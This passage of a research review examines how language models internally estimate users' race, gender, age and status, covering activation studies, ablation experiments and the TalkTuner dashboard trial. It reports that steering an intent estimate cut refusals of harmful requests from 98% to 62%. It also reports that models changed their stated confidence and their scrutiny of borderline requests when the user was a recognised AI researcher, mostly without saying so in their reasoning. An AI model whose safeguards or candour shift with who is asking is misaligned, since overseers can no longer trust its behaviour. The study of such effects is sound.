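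There are nine kinds of cue, each with 50 pairs of conversations. Three concern race (Black, Asian or White), two concern gender, and four concern age (children, adolescents, adults and older adults).

To measure the internal effect of the cues, the researchers take the activations A at layer L and the last token of the request x, after the conversation C. The activation difference for one pair is

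ΔA_L = A_L(C_cue, x) − A_L(C_neutral, x).

They then divide its length by the length of the activations that the request produces without any conversation before it:

s_L = ‖ΔA_L‖ / ‖A_L(x)‖.

If the difference has length 12 and the activations for the bare request have length 40, s is 12/40, or 0.3. The division makes layers comparable, since activations are much larger in some layers than in others. The final score is the average of s over ten layers.

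The team chose those layers by activation patching, copying activations at the last token from the cued conversation into the neutral one. The score uses the ten layers where patching shifted the probabilities for the answer's first word most toward those in the cued conversation.

Two other measures describe the change in the answers. The first compares the plots of the recommended films. A separate language model turns the five plot summaries in each list into a vector e, and the distance between the lists is

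d = 1 − cos(e_cue, e_neutral),

which is 0 for identical lists. The second is the content alignment ratio (CAR), the share of the five films that GPT-4o labels as typical of the group. The researchers use the change in that share, CAR_cue − CAR_neutral. If the neutral list has no films typical of Black culture and the cued list includes *Moonlight* and *Get Out*, the change is 0.4.

One of the researchers also labeled 90 of the films without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two sets of labels matched on 93% of the films for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age, so the age labels are the least reliable.

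### How closely activations and answers move together

The cues changed the recommendations in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and group. The test was lenient because it counted a shift on either measure, but chance alone would produce only about four or five such results. Black and child cues shifted the answers of every model, while White cues shifted the answers of none. The next table shows how strongly the internal score s correlates with each measure of the answers for these three groups.

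| Cue | Models that shifted | Correlation with plot distance | Correlation with change in typical films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5 of 5 | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Child | 5 of 5 | 0.39 to 0.71 | 0.48 to 0.80 |
| White | 0 of 5 | At most 0.34 | 0.18 in the only model with enough change to measure |

The highest correlation in the study is 0.87, for Asian cues and plot distance in Llama, which means the internal score accounts for about three quarters of the variation in how far the lists moved. For adolescent and adult cues in the same model, the correlation with plot distance is below 0.2. Correlations were generally higher where the answers shifted more. This is partly a statistical effect, because the score has little variation to track when the answers hardly change.

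The result for White cues might mean that these models treat users as white unless something suggests otherwise. A more mundane explanation is that the White cues in the conversations aren't associated with any particular films.

The correlations are less surprising than they look, because the researchers selected the layers where activations drive the answer and used the same conversations for the selection and the correlations. The score also measures only how far a conversation moved the activations, not whether they moved toward "Black user" or toward anything about the user. Still, a single reading taken before the model writes its first word predicts fairly well how much the whole list will change.

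The team repeated the test on Llama with requests for books and articles. The correlations for Black and child cues persisted. For female cues, the correlation with the change in typical content dropped from 0.66 for films to 0.17 for books and −0.10 for articles, so a result for one kind of recommendation may not apply to another.

### Two cues in one conversation

Real users give off several cues at once. To study combinations, the team wrote four-turn conversations with two cues for one attribute and two for another, such as race and gender. For comparison, they replaced one pair of cues with neutral filler and kept the other. They then tested how well the activation difference for the mixed conversation, v_AB, can be built from the two single-cue differences:

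v_AB ≈ αv_A + βv_B.

If the signals simply added up, both weights would be 1. For race and gender in Llama they average 0.84 and 0.80. The quality of the fit is

ρ = 1 − ‖v_AB − (αv_A + βv_B)‖ / ‖v_AB‖,

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. It averages 0.65 across the five models, compared with 0.44 when only the better of the two single-cue differences is available and 0.10 when both come from a different conversation. Some overlap is inevitable because all three differences subtract the same neutral activations. But if the activations were otherwise unrelated, that would produce a fit of only about 0.18. The internal signals of two cues therefore do roughly add.

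The effects of two cues on the answers don't seem to add together. In the three models where the researchers measured this, the plot distance for two cues was 28% to 38% less than the sum of the single-cue distances. If a race cue alone moves the list by 0.20 and a gender cue alone by 0.10, both together would move it by around 0.2 instead of 0.30. This could be because the list has only five films, so a film that reflects one cue takes the place of a film that might have reflected the other.

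Part of the shortfall may come from the measure. Almost any rewording, even one unrelated to demographics, changes a film list a little. Each single-cue distance includes this background change, so the sum counts it twice, while the distance for the mixed conversation counts it once. The film labels avoid this problem because the researchers subtract the neutral list's score. On that measure, a second cue made almost no difference on average to how many films matched the first (the departure from simple addition was −0.0007). The exceptions were mostly in Llama and Qwen3-14B. In Llama, switching from White to Black cues raised the share of films typical of a racial group by 0.26 when the user also gave female cues, but by only 0.10 when the user gave male cues.

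### Removing the signal

The researchers also tried to switch the effect off in Llama, Mistral and Qwen3-8B. They averaged the activation differences for one attribute over many conversations, removed the part shared with the other attribute, and scaled the result to a direction v of length one. While the model wrote its list, they replaced the activations h with

h′ = h − α(h·v)v.

At α = 1, this is ordinary ablation. The team tried values up to 5, which is a different kind of intervention. At 5, the component is four times its original size and points the opposite way. They compared the results with those from instructing the model in the prompt to ignore demographics.

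On plot distance, ablation matched or outperformed the instruction in 16 of 18 tests. In Qwen3-8B its effect was up to 9.2 times as large, but the shifts behind that ratio were small, at 0.055 and 0.006. Any edit that disrupts the list increases plot distance. At α = 5, only 39% to 59% of the recommendations stayed the same, and random edits of matching size also shifted the plots.

The film labels are more informative because they count content for each attribute separately. The table shows some of the results. Negative numbers mean a drop in the share of typical films. The ablation figures use the strength that worked best in each test.

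| Model and cues | Attribute removed | Change after ablation | Change after instruction | Effect of ablation on the other attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, race and gender | Gender | −0.169 | +0.022 | +0.004 |
| Llama, race and gender | Race | −0.030 | +0.025 | +0.002 |
| Llama, race and age | Age | +0.018 | −0.073 | −0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B, race and age | Race | −0.130 | −0.049 | −0.104 |
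| Qwen3-8B, gender and age | Gender | −0.030 | +0.007 | −0.128 |

Ablation worked best in Mistral, where it removed nearly one gender-typical film from each list of five without affecting the number of race-typical films. In Qwen3-8B, removing content tied to one attribute tended to remove content tied to the other too, and in the last row the other attribute's content fell four times as much as the targeted content. The targeted content fell significantly in seven of the 18 tests, and in three of those the other attribute's content was unaffected.

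By this measure, ablation's advantage over telling the model to ignore demographics is also much smaller. Ablation did better in 11 of the 18 tests, but in Llama the instruction did better in four of six. Exact deletion is weaker still. In Qwen3-8B with race and gender cues, it lowered the share of race-typical films by 0.019, while the instruction lowered it by 0.044.

Even so, exact deletion is the cleaner causal test. With race and age cues in Qwen3-8B, it reduced race-typical films by 0.060 in a separate run, whereas a random edit of the same size slightly increased them. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 0.6 percentage points. So in at least some of these models, a direction that ordinary cues produce contributes to the answer.

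### A cue also brings a topic

What that direction represents is much less certain. A user who mentions Kwanzaa tells the model something about themselves, but also introduces Black American culture as a topic. A model that only follows the topic would recommend *Moonlight* to a white teacher preparing a lesson on Kwanzaa. Similarly, questions about playground games could lead a model to recommend family films whether the user is a child or a parent.

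The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that the model infers an identity first. Their matched design can't separate the effect of the suggested identity from the effect of the topic, because each cue changes both. The text-only floor raises the same difficulty for probes.

A shared topic is an especially plausible explanation here because film recommendations are unusually close in subject to cultural references, holidays and hobbies. It would be a less obvious explanation if the same cues changed which tax form the model recommended.

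### Names and writing style

A name can suggest gender without introducing a topic. For comparison, *It's How You Ask* (August 2026) varied writing style. The study used GPT-4 to rewrite each of 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One version has more features that linguists associate with women, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and expressive adjectives. The other has fewer and is more direct. In the four models tested, answers to the first version were generally plainer and easier to read, although the effect was weak for resignation letters.

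The researchers then added "Sign off as" and a common male or female name to each request, so they could vary name and style independently. The next table shows the average reading ease of the resulting job applications. Higher scores mean easier text.

| Style of the request | Woman's name | Man's name |
|---|---|---|
| More common among women | 34.2 | 34.4 |
| More common among men | 31.0 | 30.4 |

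Changing the style moves the score by 3 to 4 points, while changing the name moves it by less than one. Names had no significant effect on any complexity measure or stylistic feature in any type of document. Yet a probe can read the gender of the name from the activations, though less accurately than the style (0.717 against 0.988).

This is the clearest example in the literature of a gender signal that researchers can read but that seems to have no effect. However, the signal and the answers may come from different models. The probes read the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, while the study's results on answers come from GPT-4 unless it specifies another model, and it specifies none for the test with names.

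The null result also doesn't show that names never affect answers. There is no reason to expect a letter signed by Emily to need shorter words than one signed by Michael. A model could have an internal estimate of the user's gender that affects its advice about clothes but not how it writes a job application. The instruction also names the person who signs the letter, who may not be the user.

*It's How You Ask* suggests that models may use writing style as a proxy for gender, partly because the probes read both best at layer 5 of 28. But two unrelated signals can peak at the same layer, and the study also suggests that style and gender lie along largely separate directions. A simpler explanation is that the models respond to the style itself, giving a hesitant, chatty request a plainer answer whoever wrote it. The study found that the complexity of the request explains at most 34% of the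 variation in the complexity of the answer, which is evidence against simple copying but doesn't require the models to infer gender.

Some of the effect could also come from how odd some of the rewritten requests are. People rated the realism of the versions in the style associated with women at 3.35 out of 5, and the others at 4.33. One rewritten request was for GPT-4 to "sort of polish up" a cover letter, followed by two tag questions in a row.

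### Real conversations and high-stakes questions

All of these conversations are artificial or partly rewritten. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, by Neplenbroek and colleagues, uses real conversations, the same ones used to train its probes. The PRISM dataset supplied 8,011 conversations by 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Another 26,521 came from the Community Alignment Dataset, by 1,220 participants in India and the United States, most of whom received an opening question.

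At the end of each conversation, the researchers added questions about government benefits, medical care, the law, politics and what salary to ask for, with 50 in each area. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answered them. The questions were the same for everyone, so any difference in the answers must come from the earlier conversation.

The differences between demographic groups were small. Where a model's recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was $360 on average and $571 at most. On the yes-or-no questions, groups differed on at most about 2.5 of the 50 answers. Recommended salaries varied far more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000.

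One possible reason is that a single conversation contains little information about a person's group, which would limit the group's effect on the answers. The team's probes read the participants' attributes poorly, with a macro F1 of about 0.4 at best when all classes were included. Gemma's scores on the Community Alignment conversations mostly stayed below 0.3. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to read, perhaps because it shows directly in how people write.

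To find out what does affect the answers, the researchers fitted regressions that predict each model's answers from the user's demographics, the topic, and features such as emotion, politeness and sentence length. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommended salaries, while those about tight budgets or job searches led to lower ones. For Llama's salary recommendations on the Community Alignment conversations, all the predictors together explain 77.5% of the variation. Topic alone explains a smaller share, which the researchers don't report.

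A simpler comparison on PRISM shows how much topic and group each affect the salaries Gemma recommends. The table gives the average difference in recommended salary between two different users.

| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,678 | $1,681 |

In PRISM, two users from the same group who discuss the same topic get salaries that differ by almost $1,500. A different topic adds more than $170 to that difference, and a different group adds at most $14. Most of the variation therefore comes from something other than group or topic. The topics are also broad, with 22 clusters compared with 560 opening questions in the other dataset, so two conversations on the same topic can be quite different.

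Topic can also act as a proxy for demographic group. Younger participants discussed job searches more often, and job searches lower the recommended salary, which would help explain why younger users got slightly lower figures. Adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of demographic features by about 14%, which supports the proxy explanation only modestly.

### A topic can be the evidence for an identity

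These findings weaken the case that demographic estimates drive answers in ordinary conversations. They don't rule out that possibility, because Neplenbroek and colleagues compared topic with the users' actual demographics, not with what the models assumed about them.

Suppose a user asks about luxury resorts and then about a salary. The model might carry over the association with expensive things and name a high figure. Or it might infer that the user is wealthy and used to a high income, and advise accordingly. In both cases the topic predicts the salary better than the user's true group does, especially if the researchers gave the user the opening question. Neither dataset lists income as an attribute, so the regressions couldn't have detected this inference even for users whom the model assessed correctly.

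A measurement of the model's own estimate is still missing. Researchers could ask the model for the user's likely income after each conversation, as Holmov and colleagues do, and check whether that estimate predicts the recommended salary among users who discuss the same topic. They could then ablate the direction for income in the conversations about luxury travel. If the recommended salary stayed high, the topic would be affecting it in some other way.

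Holmov and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 390 questions, many of which it should refuse, and measured how far its user vector lay along the direction from adversarial to benign intent. Without steering, this number alone predicted with 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse. But the question is the only evidence of the user's intent, so the number may just reflect how dangerous the question is.

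In their steering experiment, pushing the estimate toward benign intent cut refusals of the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%, while steering the gender estimate had about as little effect as a random push. Something related to intent therefore contributes to refusals. However, the intent vector could represent "harmless request" rather than "harmless user", and it points in nearly the same direction as the vectors for trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly tone.

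### When frontier models recognize the user

The best evidence that the largest models adapt to who is asking involves individuals the models recognize. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, each supplied through an email address, a folder name and a short memory file. The identities were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. Because the tasks didn't change, differences in topic can't explain differences in the results.

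With well-known AI figures, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would do, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. These average effects are small, but the effects were much larger for certain people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own actions fell by 5 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests from her as suspicious.

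Celebrities from outside AI had almost no effect on Claude's confidence in its own actions, so fame alone does not explain the difference. Invented employees of the same organizations had effects in the same direction as the well-known figures, but smaller ones. Part of the difference therefore seems to come from an employer's name such as "Anthropic", perhaps because it suggests AI safety as a topic, and the rest from recognition of the particular person.

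Zhong and colleagues then tested the effect of Askell's identity on 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. When the user was presented as Askell, 22 reported lower confidence in their own actions than they did with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

In the main experiment, the user's identity came up in Claude's reasoning in only 0.84% of trials, though the researchers could see only summaries of Sonnet 5's reasoning. It came up in fewer than 2% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, even though their behavior changed. When the researchers turned off Sonnet 5's reasoning, its confidence in its own actions still fell by about 5 points for Askell, so the effect doesn't depend on written reasoning about who the user is.

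The team stated the identities outright in these tests, and the results mostly concern a few dozen researchers who are covered extensively in the models' training data. The team also didn't examine the commercial models' activations, so it is still unknown how recognizing a name changes the answer.

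## A trial in which people saw and changed the chatbot's estimate of them

In most experiments on user models, users don't see the estimate. In 2024 the Harvard team reported a trial in which 19 people could see it on the team's dashboard, TalkTuner. The trial was partly about interface design, but it is also one of the few tests of these probes on people who typed their own messages and could tell the researchers who they were.

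### The display and its controls

TalkTuner shows its percentages for the four attributes in a panel beside an ordinary chat window. They start at "unknown" and change after every turn. Users who disagree with a reading, or want to see the effect of a different one, can pin the attribute to another value and have the chatbot rewrite its answer. In the example on the project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, the chatbot recommends more masculine clothes after the user pins gender to male.

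The displayed percentages come from the reading probes, but the pin uses the control probes, so a user who corrects a percentage steers the model along a slightly different direction from the one that produced it.

The 19 participants were mostly highly educated. They did three tasks, such as planning a trip, with three versions of the interface: a plain chat, a chat with the readings, and a chat with both the readings and the controls.

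### How often the readings were right

After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. On simulated users, the reading probes averaged 96% accuracy for the same attributes.

The 78% figure excludes socioeconomic status. Participants can state their age or level of education, but "lower", "middle" and "upper" have no agreed boundaries. A graduate student with a small income and wealthy parents could truthfully give more than one answer, so there is no clear correct answer to check the reading against.

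The 78% needs a baseline, because the participants resembled each other. Suppose that 18 of the 19 were adults and 17 had been to college (invented but plausible numbers). A display that always showed "adult" and "college or beyond", and tossed a coin for gender, would average

(18/19 + 17/19 + 1/2) / 3 ≈ 0.78.

So in a group like this, a display that ignored the conversation could do as well as the probes. Random guessing among the classes is too easy a comparison, because it would be right only 36% of the time.

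Accuracy rose as the conversations went on, which counts against this deflating explanation, because a fixed guess would not improve. But the panel starts at "unknown", and if the researchers counted that as a miss, part of the rise is only the panel moving off its starting value. Weaver describes the chatbot as becoming more accurate as it engaged with more users. That seems to be a misunderstanding, since the team had trained the probes beforehand and, according to the project page, the rise happened within conversations.

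Across all turns, the readings were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% of the time for women. A male default like the one in Llama-3.2-3B would produce a gap in this direction. But with 19 people split into two groups, one person's readings can move a group's average by up to about ten points, so one or two unusual participants could explain the whole gap.

### A wrong reading that matched the answers

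In one session, the panel classified a man as a woman, and the chatbot's behavior matched that classification. The probe was therefore right about how the chatbot was treating him, although the usual scoring would count the classification as an error.

He would have learned nothing about that treatment from a panel that displayed his true gender. The 78% compares the readings with participants' actual characteristics, so it doesn't measure how accurately the panel shows the chatbot's estimate. That accuracy could be higher or lower than 78%.

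But the probe and the chatbot could have reacted separately to the same words in the man's messages, without the chatbot storing a gender for him. One case can't show which happened. A larger trial could compare each probe reading with both the participant's own gender and the gender implied by the chatbot's answers, looking only at conversations where the two genders differ.

### What participants found with the controls

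Participants experimented with the controls that changed the chatbot's estimate of them. One, who was planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set socioeconomic status to low, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Participants also got shorter answers at lower levels of education or status, and more detailed ones after setting gender to male. The project page lists the gender difference among the stereotypes that the dashboard helped people identify.

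These comparisons have one advantage over the scored test, in which GPT-4 compared only answers steered in opposite directions. A participant who pins an attribute has already seen the chatbot's unsteered answer, and so can see that the new one is two days shorter. A user who received only the eight-day version might have assumed the missing days were a mistake.

These observations come from single sessions, and random word choice may account for some of the changes. A person who has just set their status to "low" will also be looking for signs of worse treatment, and will probably remember a shortened holiday better than an unchanged one. Researchers could easily check the difference in detail by having the model answer 100 requests three times each, with gender fixed as male, fixed as female and left alone, and counting the words in the answers.

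### Wanting to see the estimate and disliking it

Participants wanted to see the estimate, with an average rating of 6.11 out of 7. The project page also counts how many of them expressed particular reactions:

| Reaction | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it in future | 11 |
| Found it engaging and interesting | 9 |
| Were surprised that a user model existed and was accurate | 8 |
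| Felt that it made the chatbot more transparent | 7 |

The last two rows count people who raised the point explicitly, so the 12 who did not mention transparency need not have disagreed.

Many of the same features made people uneasy. One participant disliked the thought that "AI is analyzing who I am behind the screen", and others worried about privacy. Another participant reasoned that if the user model is always there, being able to see and adjust it is better than having it hidden. One participant pointed out that someone with a low socioeconomic status might not enjoy having to select "low" by hand when using the controls.

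Participants trusted the chatbot more when its estimates of them were accurate and less when the controls exposed stereotypes in its answers. The loss of trust seems reasonable, since they had learned of a flaw in those answers. The gain is harder to justify, because a chatbot that has correctly worked out someone's age may still give that person bad medical advice.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture of interest and unease among ChatGPT users. In the study, 18 people rated 215 inferences about themselves. A separate program had drawn these from the text of their past chats, so the study provides no evidence about ChatGPT's activations. Comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, yet 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.74 for inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising, compared with 4.82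 for those that felt neither.

Participants were uncomfortable with some inferences even when they were accurate. They rated 15 inferences as accurate but uncomfortable, and another 22 as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant felt that an accurate inference about legal records and gender identity was something of a violation. Comfort also depended on who would use the information, averaging 3.75 for the AI platform itself, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for third-party tools that act on the user's behalf. These averages may overstate the general public's comfort, because people willing to upload their ChatGPT history to a research tool probably worry less about privacy than most.

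Monteiro and colleagues distinguish between people's wish to correct an unwelcome inference and their wish to keep it but limit who can use it. TalkTuner's pin lets users correct an inference but not limit who can use it. Users who only want the estimate removed may not be able to do that either, because steering toward "no information" mostly failed when Neplenbroek and colleagues tried it.

### The dashboard since 2024

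In May 2025 Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, described his session with the dashboard in *The Atlantic*. Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing* quotes the details. Zittrain asked for a baby shower gift suggestion. The panel showed a young, female, middle-class user, and the chatbot suggested diapers and wipes or a gift certificate. When he added that the party was on Manhattan's Upper East Side, the status reading changed to upper class and the chatbot suggested Gucci and Cartier. He then wrote that the baby was his boss's and that he would take the subway from his factory job in Queens. The readings changed to working class and male, and the chatbot suggested a baby blanket or a thank-you card.

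The readings and the suggested gifts changed together, as one would expect if the estimate drives the advice. But each new sentence also changed the request, much as the cues in the film conversations introduced their own topics. To separate the two effects, a user could use the controls to hold status at middle class before mentioning the address, then check whether the chatbot still suggests Gucci.

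The version that Weaver described in December 2025 has sliders and covers race, which was not among the four attributes in 2024. A Harvard notice of Weaver's article from February 2026 also lists race, along with age, gender and class. Neither gives an accuracy figure for race. One is fairly obviously needed, because Weaver also says that even "Hi, how are you?" might move the age reading from "child" to "adolescent" or "adult". A greeting contains almost no information about age, so the change is probably noise.

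Harvard's Berkman Klein Center held a workshop on the subject in 2025. Participants objected that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that a simple interface can hide how complicated the underlying system is. They proposed testing on real conversations as well as synthetic ones, and giving users access to the traits inferred about them.

The designers are unsure how much to display. Viégas and Wattenberg mention a coding assistant that accurately estimates the programmer's skill, which some users would find reassuring and others insulting. They suggest judging each feature by the old rule that speech should be true, necessary and kind. The first test fits a dashboard poorly if "true" means true of the user. The false reading that classified a man as a woman was more useful to him than a correct one would have been, because it explained the answers he was getting. Viégas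 and Wattenberg also propose drawing attention to sudden changes, such as the swings in Zittrain's session, and to any sign that the system rates the user negatively.

### Larger trials of related tools

No larger trial of TalkTuner seems to have followed, but other groups have tested interfaces built on the same techniques. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) compared three ways for users to control the steering of Gemma 2 9B with writing their preferences in the prompt. In one, users first chose between sample responses to set the steering strength. The outputs followed users' preferences in this exploratory study, but the controls act on what the user likes and do not address the chatbot's estimate of who the user is.

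Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) report the closest larger trial in *Neural Transparency*. They asked 80 people, recruited online in the US, to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. A randomly assigned group saw a chart of the chatbot's predicted personality under those instructions, with traits such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity. To make the chart, the software took Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the last token of the instructions and projected them onto a direction for each trait. The chart therefore showed a prediction about the chatbot, whereas TalkTuner displays an estimate of the user.

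People who saw the chart trusted the chatbot significantly more, but they did not revise their instructions more often. Across the whole trial, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyze, meaning that their forecasts differed from the scores computed from the activations. Those scores are themselves only predictions of how the chatbot will behave. The researchers had also rescaled the scores by the most extreme values they could produce, and there is no particular reason to expect a person's 0-to-10 rating to match that scale.

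The increase in trust may not be good, because some of the displayed scores were poor measures of their traits. When Karny and colleagues wrote test instructions that called for a trait at five different levels, the intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for traits such as empathy and formality, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. People may trust a chatbot more simply because it comes with a chart. A larger trial of TalkTuner could test this by showing some participants the readings from a stranger's conversation. If their trust rose as much as everyone else's, the panel's accuracy would explain little of the increase.
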